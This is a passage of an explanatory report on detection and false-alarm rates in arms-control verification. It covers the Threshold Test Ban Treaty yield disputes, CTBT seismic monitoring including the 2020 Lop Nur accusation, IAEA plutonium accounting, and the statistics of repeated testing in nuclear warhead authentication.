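| Challenged cheating worth 0.5, not 0.2 | Impossible | 48% |
| Challenged compliance worth 0.5, not 0 | 51% | 27% |

The system with 50% detection and 5% false alarms deters cheating in three of the four cases, while the one with 90% detection and 70% false alarms deters it in only one. Keeping false alarms rare is therefore a fairly safe choice when the inspectee's values are uncertain, though neither system deters an inspectee that is tempted strongly enough to cheat.

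The 90% system fails to deter in the original example because Weissenberger assumes that a falsely challenged complier gets the worst outcome. Raising the value of that outcome from 0 to 0.06 would be just enough for the system to deter cheating. Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm hurts a state less than being caught cheating, which seems more plausible where the state can clear its name. Weissenberger's ranking fits better where a challenge ends the agreement and leaves the complier without the weapons that a cheater would have.

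The results of O'Neill's first example depend on the inspectee's values mainly when the test is poor. Suppose a false accusation harms a complier half as much as an accusation harms a cheater, instead of not at all. With the original indicator, the inspector would accuse 36% of compliers instead of 22%, and cheating would stay at 53%. With the improved indicator, the inspector would still accuse about 6% of compliers, and cheating would stay at 12%.

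Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) write in *Inspection Games over Time* that in many applications analysts can estimate the payoffs only very roughly or not at all. They therefore look for inspection plans that are best whatever the payoffs are.

One of their examples is a site that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year, with a single extra inspection at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Every inspection finds any violation already under way, and there are no false alarms. The inspectors should choose the first quarter with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6. With these probabilities, a violation that begins at the start of the year or after the first or second quarter lasts five and a half months on average before they find it. If it begins after the third quarter, they find it within three months. A state complies if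 the penalty outweighs what it could gain in five and a half months. The inspectors do not need to know whether the penalty is that large, because the same plan is best either way.

False alarms make such plans harder to find. They harm both sides, so the calculation has to include that harm as well as the gains from cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger list several games in which one plan remains best despite false alarms, and several others in which one plan is best only if the false-alarm rate is zero.

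A detection probability high enough to deter one state may be too low to deter another. Avenhaus and Krieger note that, for a single state, setting a required detection probability can replace estimating the state's gains and losses. One figure can't do this for several states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem" when they tried to use a common figure anyway.

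## How were both error rates used in monitoring nuclear test limits?

Seismologists have recorded enough explosions and earthquakes to estimate both error rates. The simplest case is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit on American and Soviet underground tests. Stations all over the world easily detect an explosion that big and can tell it from an earthquake. Governments argued instead about whether an explosion's yield (the energy it released) was over the limit.

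### Estimating a yield from seismic waves

Estimating a yield takes two steps, as van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Seismologists first measure the height of the earliest waves to arrive, take its logarithm, correct for distance and average the result over many stations. This gives a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

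Magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The bias correction is meant to allow for this difference. Without it, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for Longshot, an 80-kiloton device that the United States set off in 1965 on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits waves well.

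Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, an error in the magnitude multiplies or divides the estimated yield. If B were 0.75 (the United States kept its own value secret), a magnitude 0.23 too high would double the estimate, and one 0.23 too low would halve it. Seismologists therefore quote an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half fall between 118 and 190. The estimates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so they stretch further above the true yield than below it.

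### Where to draw the line

Suppose that any estimate above a threshold counts as an alarm, and that the estimates have an uncertainty factor of two and no bias. If the threshold is set at the 150-kiloton limit, half of all tests exactly at the limit will cause a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 300 kilotons cuts this to 2.5%, but then only half of 300-kiloton tests will cause an alarm.

More accurate estimates allow a lower line with the same false-alarm rate:

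| Uncertainty factor | Line for 2.5% false alarms | Detection of a 200-kiloton test | Detection of a 225-kiloton test | Detection of a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 21% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 28% | 50% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 58% | 86% | Over 99% |

Even the best system in the table misses over 40% of 200-kiloton tests. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, which made some of these misses acceptable.

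The 2.5% false-alarm rate is also a worst case, because it assumes that the complying state tests right at the limit. With a factor-of-two uncertainty and an alarm threshold of 300 kilotons, a 100-kiloton test would set off an alarm only about once in 1,000 times.

### The Livermore studies

Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked out both error rates for real treaty decisions. In *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1988), Judd, Strait and colleagues offered policy makers a way to organise technical and value judgements. In *Alternative interpretations of TTBT (Threshold Test-Ban Treaty) monitoring effectiveness* (1990), Bradford and Strait proposed rating the monitoring by both its false-alarm rate and its chance of missing a militarily significant violation. They noted that neither probability can be measured directly and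 that the calculations behind them had always been open to dispute.

Bradford and Sokkappa set out the equations in *A Computer Model for Analyzing Low-Yield Threshold Test Ban Treaties*, while studying a possible treaty with a lower limit. They call the alarm threshold the "decision line". A false accusation occurs if every test was within the limit but at least one estimate is above the line. A missed violation occurs if a state commits a significant violation, defined as a certain number of tests at a certain yield, but no estimate is above the line.

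Chance of a false accusation = 1 − [Φ((ln L − ln T) ÷ s)]ⁿ

Chance of a missed violation = [Φ((ln L − ln V) ÷ s)]ˣ

L is the decision line, T the treaty limit and V the yield of the violating tests. The first equation covers n complying tests at the limit, and the second covers x violating tests. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value, and s is the natural logarithm of the uncertainty factor, divided by 1.96.

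The chances of a false accusation and of detecting a violation both rise with the number of tests. If a state conducts ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons, an alarm level of 300 kilotons and an uncertainty of a factor of two give a 22% chance of at least one false accusation. Reducing that chance to 2.5% requires raising the alarm level to about 404 kilotons. A single 300-kiloton test would then have only a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, but a series of ten would have an 89% chance of setting off at least one. These figures assume that the errors are independent.

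The model can also be used to calculate how accurate the monitoring must be. If each error may have a probability of at most 5% for a single test, the uncertainty factor must be no higher than about 1.5 to distinguish a test at the limit from one at twice the limit. For a violation only 50% over the limit, it must be below 1.3. These figures are the same for a 10-kiloton limit as for a 150-kiloton one, because they depend only on the ratio of the test's yield to the limit. But Bradford and Sokkappa note that the uncertainty is typically greater at low yields, which makes a low limit harder to verify.

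The published graphs use made-up data, so they illustrate how to judge a treaty but don't assess a real one. The last part of the model adds the user's prior probability of a violation and the values of the four outcomes, then finds the best decision line with the same cost rule used to decide when to accuse.

### The accusations against the Soviet Union

The two sides began observing the limit in 1976 without ratifying the treaty. The US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests soon reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel then recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating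 a Soviet test.

That was a decision about which error to risk, hidden in the measurement. Suppose that the missing half of the correction inflated every estimate by 25% (an invented figure). With the line at 150 kilotons and an uncertainty factor of two, the false-alarm rate for tests at the limit would rise from 50% to 74%. Unbiased estimates with the line at 120 kilotons would give the same rate. An official who saw only the estimates would not know that the line had, in effect, been lowered. More precise instruments wouldn't solve the problem. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and the line at 195 kilotons, the same bias would raise the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 38%.

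From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for the geology of the two countries' test sites. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, as did roughly as many American tests when analysts measured them in the same way. If 20 tests were held exactly at the limit, measurement error alone would be expected to put about ten of the estimates above it. Van der Vink and Paine concluded that all the Soviet estimates lay within the scatter expected from a complying state.

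Defense Department witnesses misread the uncertainty factor when they told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as high as 300. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. They added that a cheater cannot choose the direction of the error, and that a 300-kiloton test is just as likely to look like 600.

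Their reply is statistically correct, but it too gives only one of the two error rates. The chance of missing a 300-kiloton test is one in 40 if the alarm threshold is 150 kilotons, but half of all tests at the limit would then cause false alarms. If the threshold is 300 kilotons, a single 300-kiloton test has an even chance of going undetected. The better answer to the Defense Department is that one such test would have been of little use. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned that the Soviets would need a sustained series to gain a military advantage. With the threshold at 300 kilotons, five tests of that size would have a 97% chance of producing at least one estimate above it, while five tests at the 150-kiloton limit would have a 12% chance of producing a false alarm.

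When asked in June 1988 why the government thought Soviet violations were likely, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that the United States could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". This answer treats poor monitoring as evidence of a violation. An estimate with a wide error range has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should leave the prior probability of a violation almost unchanged.

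### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes it. The speed of the crushing indicates the yield. Based on four trials in Nevada, the administration predicted in 1986 an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock.

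If that figure was right, CORRTEX improved on a factor of two, as the table shows. But seismic methods could also improve. Combining two kinds of seismic wave with independent random errors would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of two to 1.6, and combining three would reduce it to 1.5. Exploding bombs of known yield at the Soviet site would remove most of the bias. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests, including four for which a Norwegian station had recorded a useful type of wave. All four seismic measurements were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. The sample is small, but Congress's technology advisers had reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

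CORRTEX was also prone to error. For a yield near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 the Americans invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to watch a test measured with CORRTEX, which gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismologists estimated the yield of the same explosion at 140 kilotons, and the State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty.

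It was probably right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test has a 30% chance of measuring above 150 kilotons. The same reasoning applied to any Soviet test estimated at slightly over the limit. In its 1990 compliance report, the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely" violation and said only that past evidence had suggested breaches. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new monitoring provisions.

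### Monitoring a total ban

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, any nuclear explosion is a violation, so yield no longer determines whether a test is allowed. Analysts have to work out whether something happened, where it happened and what it was. Edenburn, Bunting and colleagues (2000) at Sandia National Laboratories modelled these steps separately in *CTBT Integrated Verification System Evaluation Model Supplement*. In their model, detection depends on how many stations respond. Location is an area on the map with a 90% chance of containing the event. Identification has two levels, because several kinds of sensor can recognise an explosion but only those that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases can show that it was nuclear. The model leaves out the further step of establishing who was responsible. Its world maps come from simulated explosions, so they show how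 well the network would catch a test but not how often an earthquake would be mistaken for one.

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network from Vienna. NTI's *Verification and Monitoring* lists 170 planned seismic stations, 80 that sample the air, 60 that listen for low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that listen in the oceans. Sixteen laboratories support them. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating, and the CTBTO (2026) said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more, a third of one per cent of the old 150-kiloton limit. It gave neither a detection probability nor a false-alarm rate for this figure.

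The network applies its thresholds in stages. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method, in which a computer registers a detection when the ratio of a signal's short-term average to its long-term average passes a set value. Software then looks for detections at several stations that could share a source, and analysts review the results. Kitov tested a more sensitive method that compares each new signal with recordings of past events nearby. It allowed every station one detection a minute, or 1,440 a day, nearly all of which must be noise. Keeping only detections from several stations that fit the same event time and place left 30 possible events over three days in a region of western China.

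Better detection also finds more innocent events that analysts must identify. The CTBTO's data centre listed over 5,000 events in a somewhat larger area between 2003 and 2025, or about 220 a year. If analysts mistook one in 1,000 for an explosion, the rate Ericsson used, this area alone would produce a false alarm every four or five years. Kitov says the newer method can lower the detection threshold tenfold. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the same error rate would then produce about two false alarms a year.

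### Two old alarms

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. American satellites had detected activity at the site, and officials in Washington suspected a nuclear test. Newspapers reported the story within weeks. Further analysis located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. Seismologists also found that a smaller event had occurred at about the same place four hours later, as one would expect after an earthquake. In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded the event was not nuclear.

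The mistake began with the event's estimated location. Activity at a test site is good evidence about an explosion there, but it says little about an event 130 kilometres away under the sea. Once the estimate changed, two reasons for suspicion that had seemed separate both failed.

The other alarm, the 1979 flash near southern Africa, remains unresolved. On 22 September, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light, which a nuclear explosion in the air produces because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. It noted that the satellite's two light sensors gave inconsistent brightness readings, which could happen if the light came from a small object close to the satellite. Many intelligence analysts thought the flash was a nuclear explosion. Later claims about radioactive iodine in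 Australian sheep and sound waves in the ocean have not settled the question.

Those who believed the flash was a nuclear test could point out that Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all confirmed as nuclear by other evidence. That record shows what share of past alarms were true, not how often the satellites gave false alarms. Most of the earlier flashes came when France and China were openly testing in the atmosphere. One false alarm every 10 or 20 years would hardly have changed that share then, but it would matter a great deal once real tests had become rare.

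### The accusation against China

In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in an interview a few days later he said Russia and China were testing in secret. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

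Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, replied the same day that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time (CTBTO, 2026). In a second CTBTO statement on 17 February, he said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. The statements are consistent because the first is about identifying a nuclear test and the second is about detecting events of any kind. Floyd added that the events were far below 500 tonnes and that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

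American officials were much more certain. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the magnitude at 2.75 and said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a wave pattern that fits an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar, especially in data from one station, and that it could not locate the event precisely. The station, in Kazakhstan, was about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies it as PS23, part of the CTBTO's own network.

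Nobody has published the two error rates for such a signal. If 80% of small explosions and 20% of small earthquakes produced this pattern at a single distant station, the likelihood ratio would be 4. Seeing the pattern should then raise an initial 5% estimate of the chance of an explosion to 17%, and a 30% estimate to 63%. Neither figure is close to Yeaw's certainty. Even a definite explosion might be chemical rather than nuclear, since Kitov suspects that most of the extra events in the region come from mining and other industry.

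Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the government had other intelligence. If it does, its prior could reasonably be much higher, but outsiders cannot check that. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way.

The State Department attributes the weak signal to decoupling, the muffling of a bomb in a large cavity. The effect depends on the cavity's radius divided by the cube root of the yield, so the same cavity muffles a small bomb better than a large one. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that a nuclear test of this magnitude would normally have a yield of perhaps tens of tons. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a test of several hundred tons could have produced the signal. Decoupling answers the objection that the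 event was too small to be a useful test, but it is not evidence that a test took place, because a small earthquake could produce an equally weak signal.

Inspectors on site could look for a cavity and for radioactive gas. The treaty provides for such inspections and leaves the final judgement on a violation to its member states, as Aust, Asada and colleagues explain in *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2008). But these inspections can't take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

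On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to detect low-yield nuclear tests remotely, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled, or muffled, test of the kind that China is accused of conducting. Experiments like this can show what a muffled explosion looks like on a seismometer. To find out how often an earthquake looks the same, analysts would also need recordings of many small earthquakes near Lop Nur, preferably from the same station in Kazakhstan.

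## How do nuclear safeguards and warhead inspections fix both error rates?

Nuclear inspectors can partly choose their error rates, because they decide how many items to check and how large a discrepancy must be to count as an alarm. Seismologists have to estimate theirs from whatever earthquakes and explosions occur. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had guidelines for both error rates since the 1970s. Its methods work well when inspectors can count the material, but much less well when they can only measure it.

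### How the IAEA defines a detection

The IAEA's standard agreement with states sets the objective of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

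The deadline for timely detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The glossary's estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) gives the IAEA's detection goals as one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel. A state that diverted plutonium metal could therefore finish the parts up to three weeks before an inspection that met the one-month goal.

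A detection probability that ignores timing can rank two arrangements wrongly. Lathrop (1981), in *Performance Indices to Aid Nuclear Material Safeguard Management Decisions*, compared two arrangements. The first gives a 10% chance of an alarm before the state has built a weapon and a 60% chance of a later alarm. The second gives a 40% chance of an alarm before and a 25% chance after. The first has the higher total detection probability, at 70% compared with 65%, but the second is four times as likely to give a warning while there is still time to act.

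The glossary treats detection probability as a combination of two chances: that inspectors select an item the state has tampered with, and that their measurement then identifies it. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when no diversion has occurred. The IAEA chooses this rate before it runs the test and usually keeps it small, for example at 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. An older guideline from its expert advisers asked for at least 90 to 95% detection with less than 5% false alarms, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

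### Checking 50 cans out of 200

Suppose that a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and that a state wants to remove 8 kg. If it empties cans completely, it must tamper with eight of them. Inspectors who check n cans at random will miss any particular tampered can with probability 1 − n/200, and will miss all eight with a probability of about (1 − n/200)⁸. Setting this equal to the chance of a miss that they are willing to accept gives the IAEA's formula:

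Number of checks = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D the number the state must tamper with, and β the accepted chance of a miss. Inspectors need about 50 checks for a 90% chance of detection (β = 0.1), 17 for 50%, and 6 for 20%. These probabilities are the agency's usual "high", "medium" and "low" verification levels. Each level is a single number, unlike the American grades of 1979.

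Inspectors choose at random which cans to check. As long as the state can't predict their choices, it gains nothing by carefully choosing which cans to empty.

It can instead take a little plutonium from many cans. If it removes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, six random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but a quick test for plutonium would not detect the loss. Inspectors therefore use a crude, fast test on many cans to find empty ones and a precise, slow test on a few to find small losses.

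The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered can they check. If they recognise only half, 50 checks give a detection probability of 66%, not 90%. The IAEA's glossary says that the detection probability achieved can be lower than the chosen level for this reason.

The formula does not account for false alarms. If a measurement wrongly flags one correctly declared can in 100, an inspection of 50 such cans has a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a measurement that wrongly flags only about one correctly declared can in 5,000. Inspectors would have to demand a larger discrepancy before raising an alarm, so they would detect fewer of the cans missing small amounts of material.

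### A missing 8 kilograms in 8,000

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, most of which moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Inspectors can't count it, so they rely on a balance that the operator draws up, usually once a year:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, even when no one has diverted any plutonium, because measurements are imperfect, some plutonium sticks to the equipment, and some leaves in waste that is hard to measure.

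For example, if a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the balance has a standard deviation of 80 kg. If no plutonium is missing, the results follow a bell curve centred on zero. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. Removing 8 kg shifts the curve right by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which raises the chance of a result above the threshold from 5% to about 6%.

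An alarm from this balance is therefore almost worthless as evidence that 8 kg is missing, because it is only 1.2 times as likely when 8 kg is missing as when nothing is. Moving the alarm threshold doesn't help. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss, the plant would have to accept an 88% false-alarm rate. At the 1% rate that the glossary now gives as an example, the chance of detection falls to 1.3%.

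Better measurement helps, but it has to be very much better:

| Measurement error | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Chance of noticing a missing 8 kg | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 132 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 0.3% | 39 kg | 9% | 79 kg |
| 0.03% | 4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |

These figures apply to a state that reports its stocks truthfully and hopes others will attribute the loss to measurement error. A state could instead falsify its records to show plutonium that is no longer there. The balance would then look normal, but inspectors could detect the shortfall by measuring the items themselves.

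### What the critics concluded

In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published similar arithmetic for a large reprocessing plant then planned at Rokkasho in Japan. Miller calculated that a loss would have to reach 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, before annual accounting had a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% false-alarm rate. (The figure is a little lower than the 263 kg in the table because it assumes a slightly smaller throughput.)

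The IAEA had acknowledged that it could not meet its 8 kg goal at such plants and had adopted a looser one based on what instruments could then detect. Kuperman and colleagues complain that the agency lowered its standard instead of improving its safeguards. By 2005 the agency had apparently dropped the looser goal as well, which Lyman thought could be a way of hiding how weak the accounting was.

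Lyman also argued that the agency should accept more false alarms in return for more detection, as travellers have done at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is reasonable for a detector that already separates guilty cases from innocent ones fairly well, but the one at the plant in the example barely does. Raising its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of noticing a missing 8 kg from 6% to only 23%, and nearly all the extra alarms would have gone off even if nothing were missing.

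Investigating a discrepancy can also be slow and expensive. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained amount had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment and had built an instrument to measure it. The instrument's uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that a bomb's worth was missing. The agency asked the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. Lyman reports that the operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg. The reduction made a large diversion very unlikely, but a remainder just under 10 kg would still exceed a significant quantity.

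### Seals, cameras and weekly accounts

James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated its reprocessing safeguards research, answered the critics in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). He agreed that current safeguards for reprocessing were not effective but thought they could be. Measurement errors of about 0.3% already seemed achievable, and operators could draw up a balance every few days, without stopping the plant, by measuring the plutonium in the tanks between process stages.

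More frequent accounting helps most against a sudden theft. The example plant handles 160 kg in each of its 50 working weeks, and a 1% measurement error on that is only 1.6 kg. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole year, each weekly test must have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which puts the alarm threshold at about 4.9 kg. The test would then have a 97% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg in a single week. Detection would be less likely in practice, because each balance also includes the error in measuring the material still inside the plant. Lovett cited an estimate that weekly accounting with a 1% measurement error could detect a loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg over a year.

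A slow theft is harder to catch, but someone who takes 160 grams a week will also have 8 kg after 50 weeks. If the weekly measurement errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the chance of detecting the total loss at the end of the year rises from 6% to 17%. If they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they don't cancel, and the chance stays at 6%.

Lovett favoured a statistical test that checks for a change in the trend of the weekly differences. A constant instrument error would not trigger it, but a theft that began partway through the year might. Lovett thought its biggest problem might be that it was too sensitive, which presumably meant more false alarms. It could also miss a theft that began when the plant opened, because the losses would look like part of the normal trend.

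The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which can show that someone has opened a tank or moved a fuel container. They can contribute far more to detection than the accounts do. To take an invented figure, if they had an 80% chance of catching the removal of 8 kg, and their errors were independent of the accounting errors, the overall detection probability would be 81%. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals or cameras to cover. Seals and cameras also raise false alarms. The IAEA says that an anomaly does not necessarily mean that someone has removed material, and that only measuring the material can settle the question, so inspectors have to rely on the accounts again.

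An accident in Britain tested these systems. In 2005 the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Accounting staff first noticed a discrepancy eight months after the leak began. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting at the plant as fully operational, a claim Lyman called a bluff. The leak shows that frequent accounting can fail badly in practice, but it is a single case, and the accounts revealed the problem before any of the plant's safety indicators did. Under the glossary's definition, an alarm about the leak would have been false, because nobody had diverted the missing plutonium.

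The critics were right about annual accounting, and Kuperman and colleagues found the IAEA still using the 1% error in 2001. But the 6% applies only to that accounting. The chance that safeguards as a whole would catch the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium also depends on the seals, the cameras and whether anyone notices the plutonium being turned into a weapon elsewhere, and none of these has a well-established detection probability.

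### Testing a warhead more than once

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles and bombers as a stand-in for the warheads they carried. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves might require inspectors to confirm that hundreds or thousands of closed containers held real warheads, without learning how they were built. The inspected country could cheat by offering fakes for dismantlement and keeping the real warheads.

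One proposal is to compare the radiation from each container with that from a warhead known to be genuine. A single comparison may make too many errors, so *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many times to repeat it. The host chooses the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a genuine warhead, and the inspector chooses the highest acceptable chance of accepting a fake.

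In their main example, a genuine warhead passes a single test 95% of the time and a fake passes 5% of the time. The host will accept a final false-alarm rate of 0.1% per warhead, and the inspector will accept a 1% chance of missing a fake. After each test, the rule works like this:

- If the item has passed three times, the inspector declares it good.
- If it has failed four times, the inspector declares it bad.
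- Otherwise, the inspector tests it again.

No item needs more than six tests, because six results must include either three passes or four failures. A genuine warhead needs 3.2 tests on average. Because the number of tests must be whole, the rule makes fewer errors of each kind than the two sides asked for. It rejects about one genuine warhead in 12,000 and accepts about one fake in 450.

Testing each warhead only once would cause about five false alarms in a batch of 100 genuine ones. In a simulation of the repeated tests, Kütt and colleagues cleared all 100 after 313 tests. In another, they hid three fakes among 100 items and found all of them after 312 tests. With the inspector's 1% limit on the chance of missing a fake, the chance of catching all three is about 97%, and the chance of catching at least one is above 99.999%.

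The number of tests needed depends on how closely a fake resembles a real warhead. If a fake passes a single test 20% of the time, a genuine warhead needs 6.3 tests on average to meet the same limits. The average rises to 8.4 tests at a 30% pass rate and 17.9 at 50%. Kütt and colleagues think that pass rates of up to 20 or 30% may be acceptable.

They also combined the rule with a way of protecting secrets. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that should reach an agreed total once the radiation from a genuine warhead is added. A genuine warhead then produces that total, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake should produce a different one. The inspector chooses which detectors to use on which item, so a host that loaded some of them differently to hide a fake could be caught.

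All these figures assume that errors are independent from one test to the next. Suppose instead that one fake in 20 sits in its container in a way that makes it pass every time, and that the others always fail. The pass rate for a single test is still 5%, but repeating the test no longer helps, so the inspector accepts 5% of fakes instead of 0.2%. Kütt and colleagues left such systematic errors for later research. Repeating a test on the same instrument has the same weakness as a two-stage check that uses the same kind of evidence in both stages.

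### Rating a whole monitoring system

Inspectors would also have to count warheads, check seals and track movements between bases. *Developing a System Evaluation Methodology for a Warhead Monitoring System* (Chen, Dale et al., 2016), from four American nuclear laboratories, sets out a way to rate all of this together. It starts with what the system should confirm, such as the declared number of warheads, and breaks this down into tasks and instruments that analysts can rate separately.

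For instruments, they use a separate identification curve for each object that might pass for a warhead. The table below gives their illustrative figures, converted into detection probabilities. In every case, the instrument wrongly rejects 1% of genuine warheads.

| Object that is not the expected warhead | Detected with a 60-minute measurement | Detected with a 120-minute measurement |
|---|---|---|
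| Object A | 40% | 85% |
| Object B | 8% | 21% |
| Object C | 23% | 96% |

Doubling the measuring time nearly solves the problem for Object C but hardly helps with Object B, which still passes 79% of the time. That is far above the pass rates that Kütt and colleagues consider acceptable for retesting.

The two papers use "false positive" for opposite errors. Kütt and colleagues mean the rejection of a genuine warhead, while Chen and colleagues mean the acceptance of a fake. A "1% false-positive rate" would therefore be an assurance to the host in the first paper and to the inspector in the second.

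For the system as a whole, Chen and colleagues measured how long inspectors take to find a first discrepancy and then to estimate its size. They simulated a country with 2,000 warheads, half of them in storage, and 12 random inspections a year. When they added undeclared warheads to the declared sites, inspectors were likely to find at least one within the first few inspections, even when there were few. Estimating how many there were took longer. In one run with 56 undeclared warheads, inspectors found none in the early inspections, and the estimates began to approach the true number only after about a year. The method doesn't cover secret sites, which the laboratories leave to other means of detection.

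They also recommend testing a system against honest mistakes, such as errors in paperwork or handling. If an inspector finds one more warhead in a storeroom than was declared, the cause may be a violation or a form filed late. A false-alarm rate that counts only instrument errors therefore understates the rate for the whole system.

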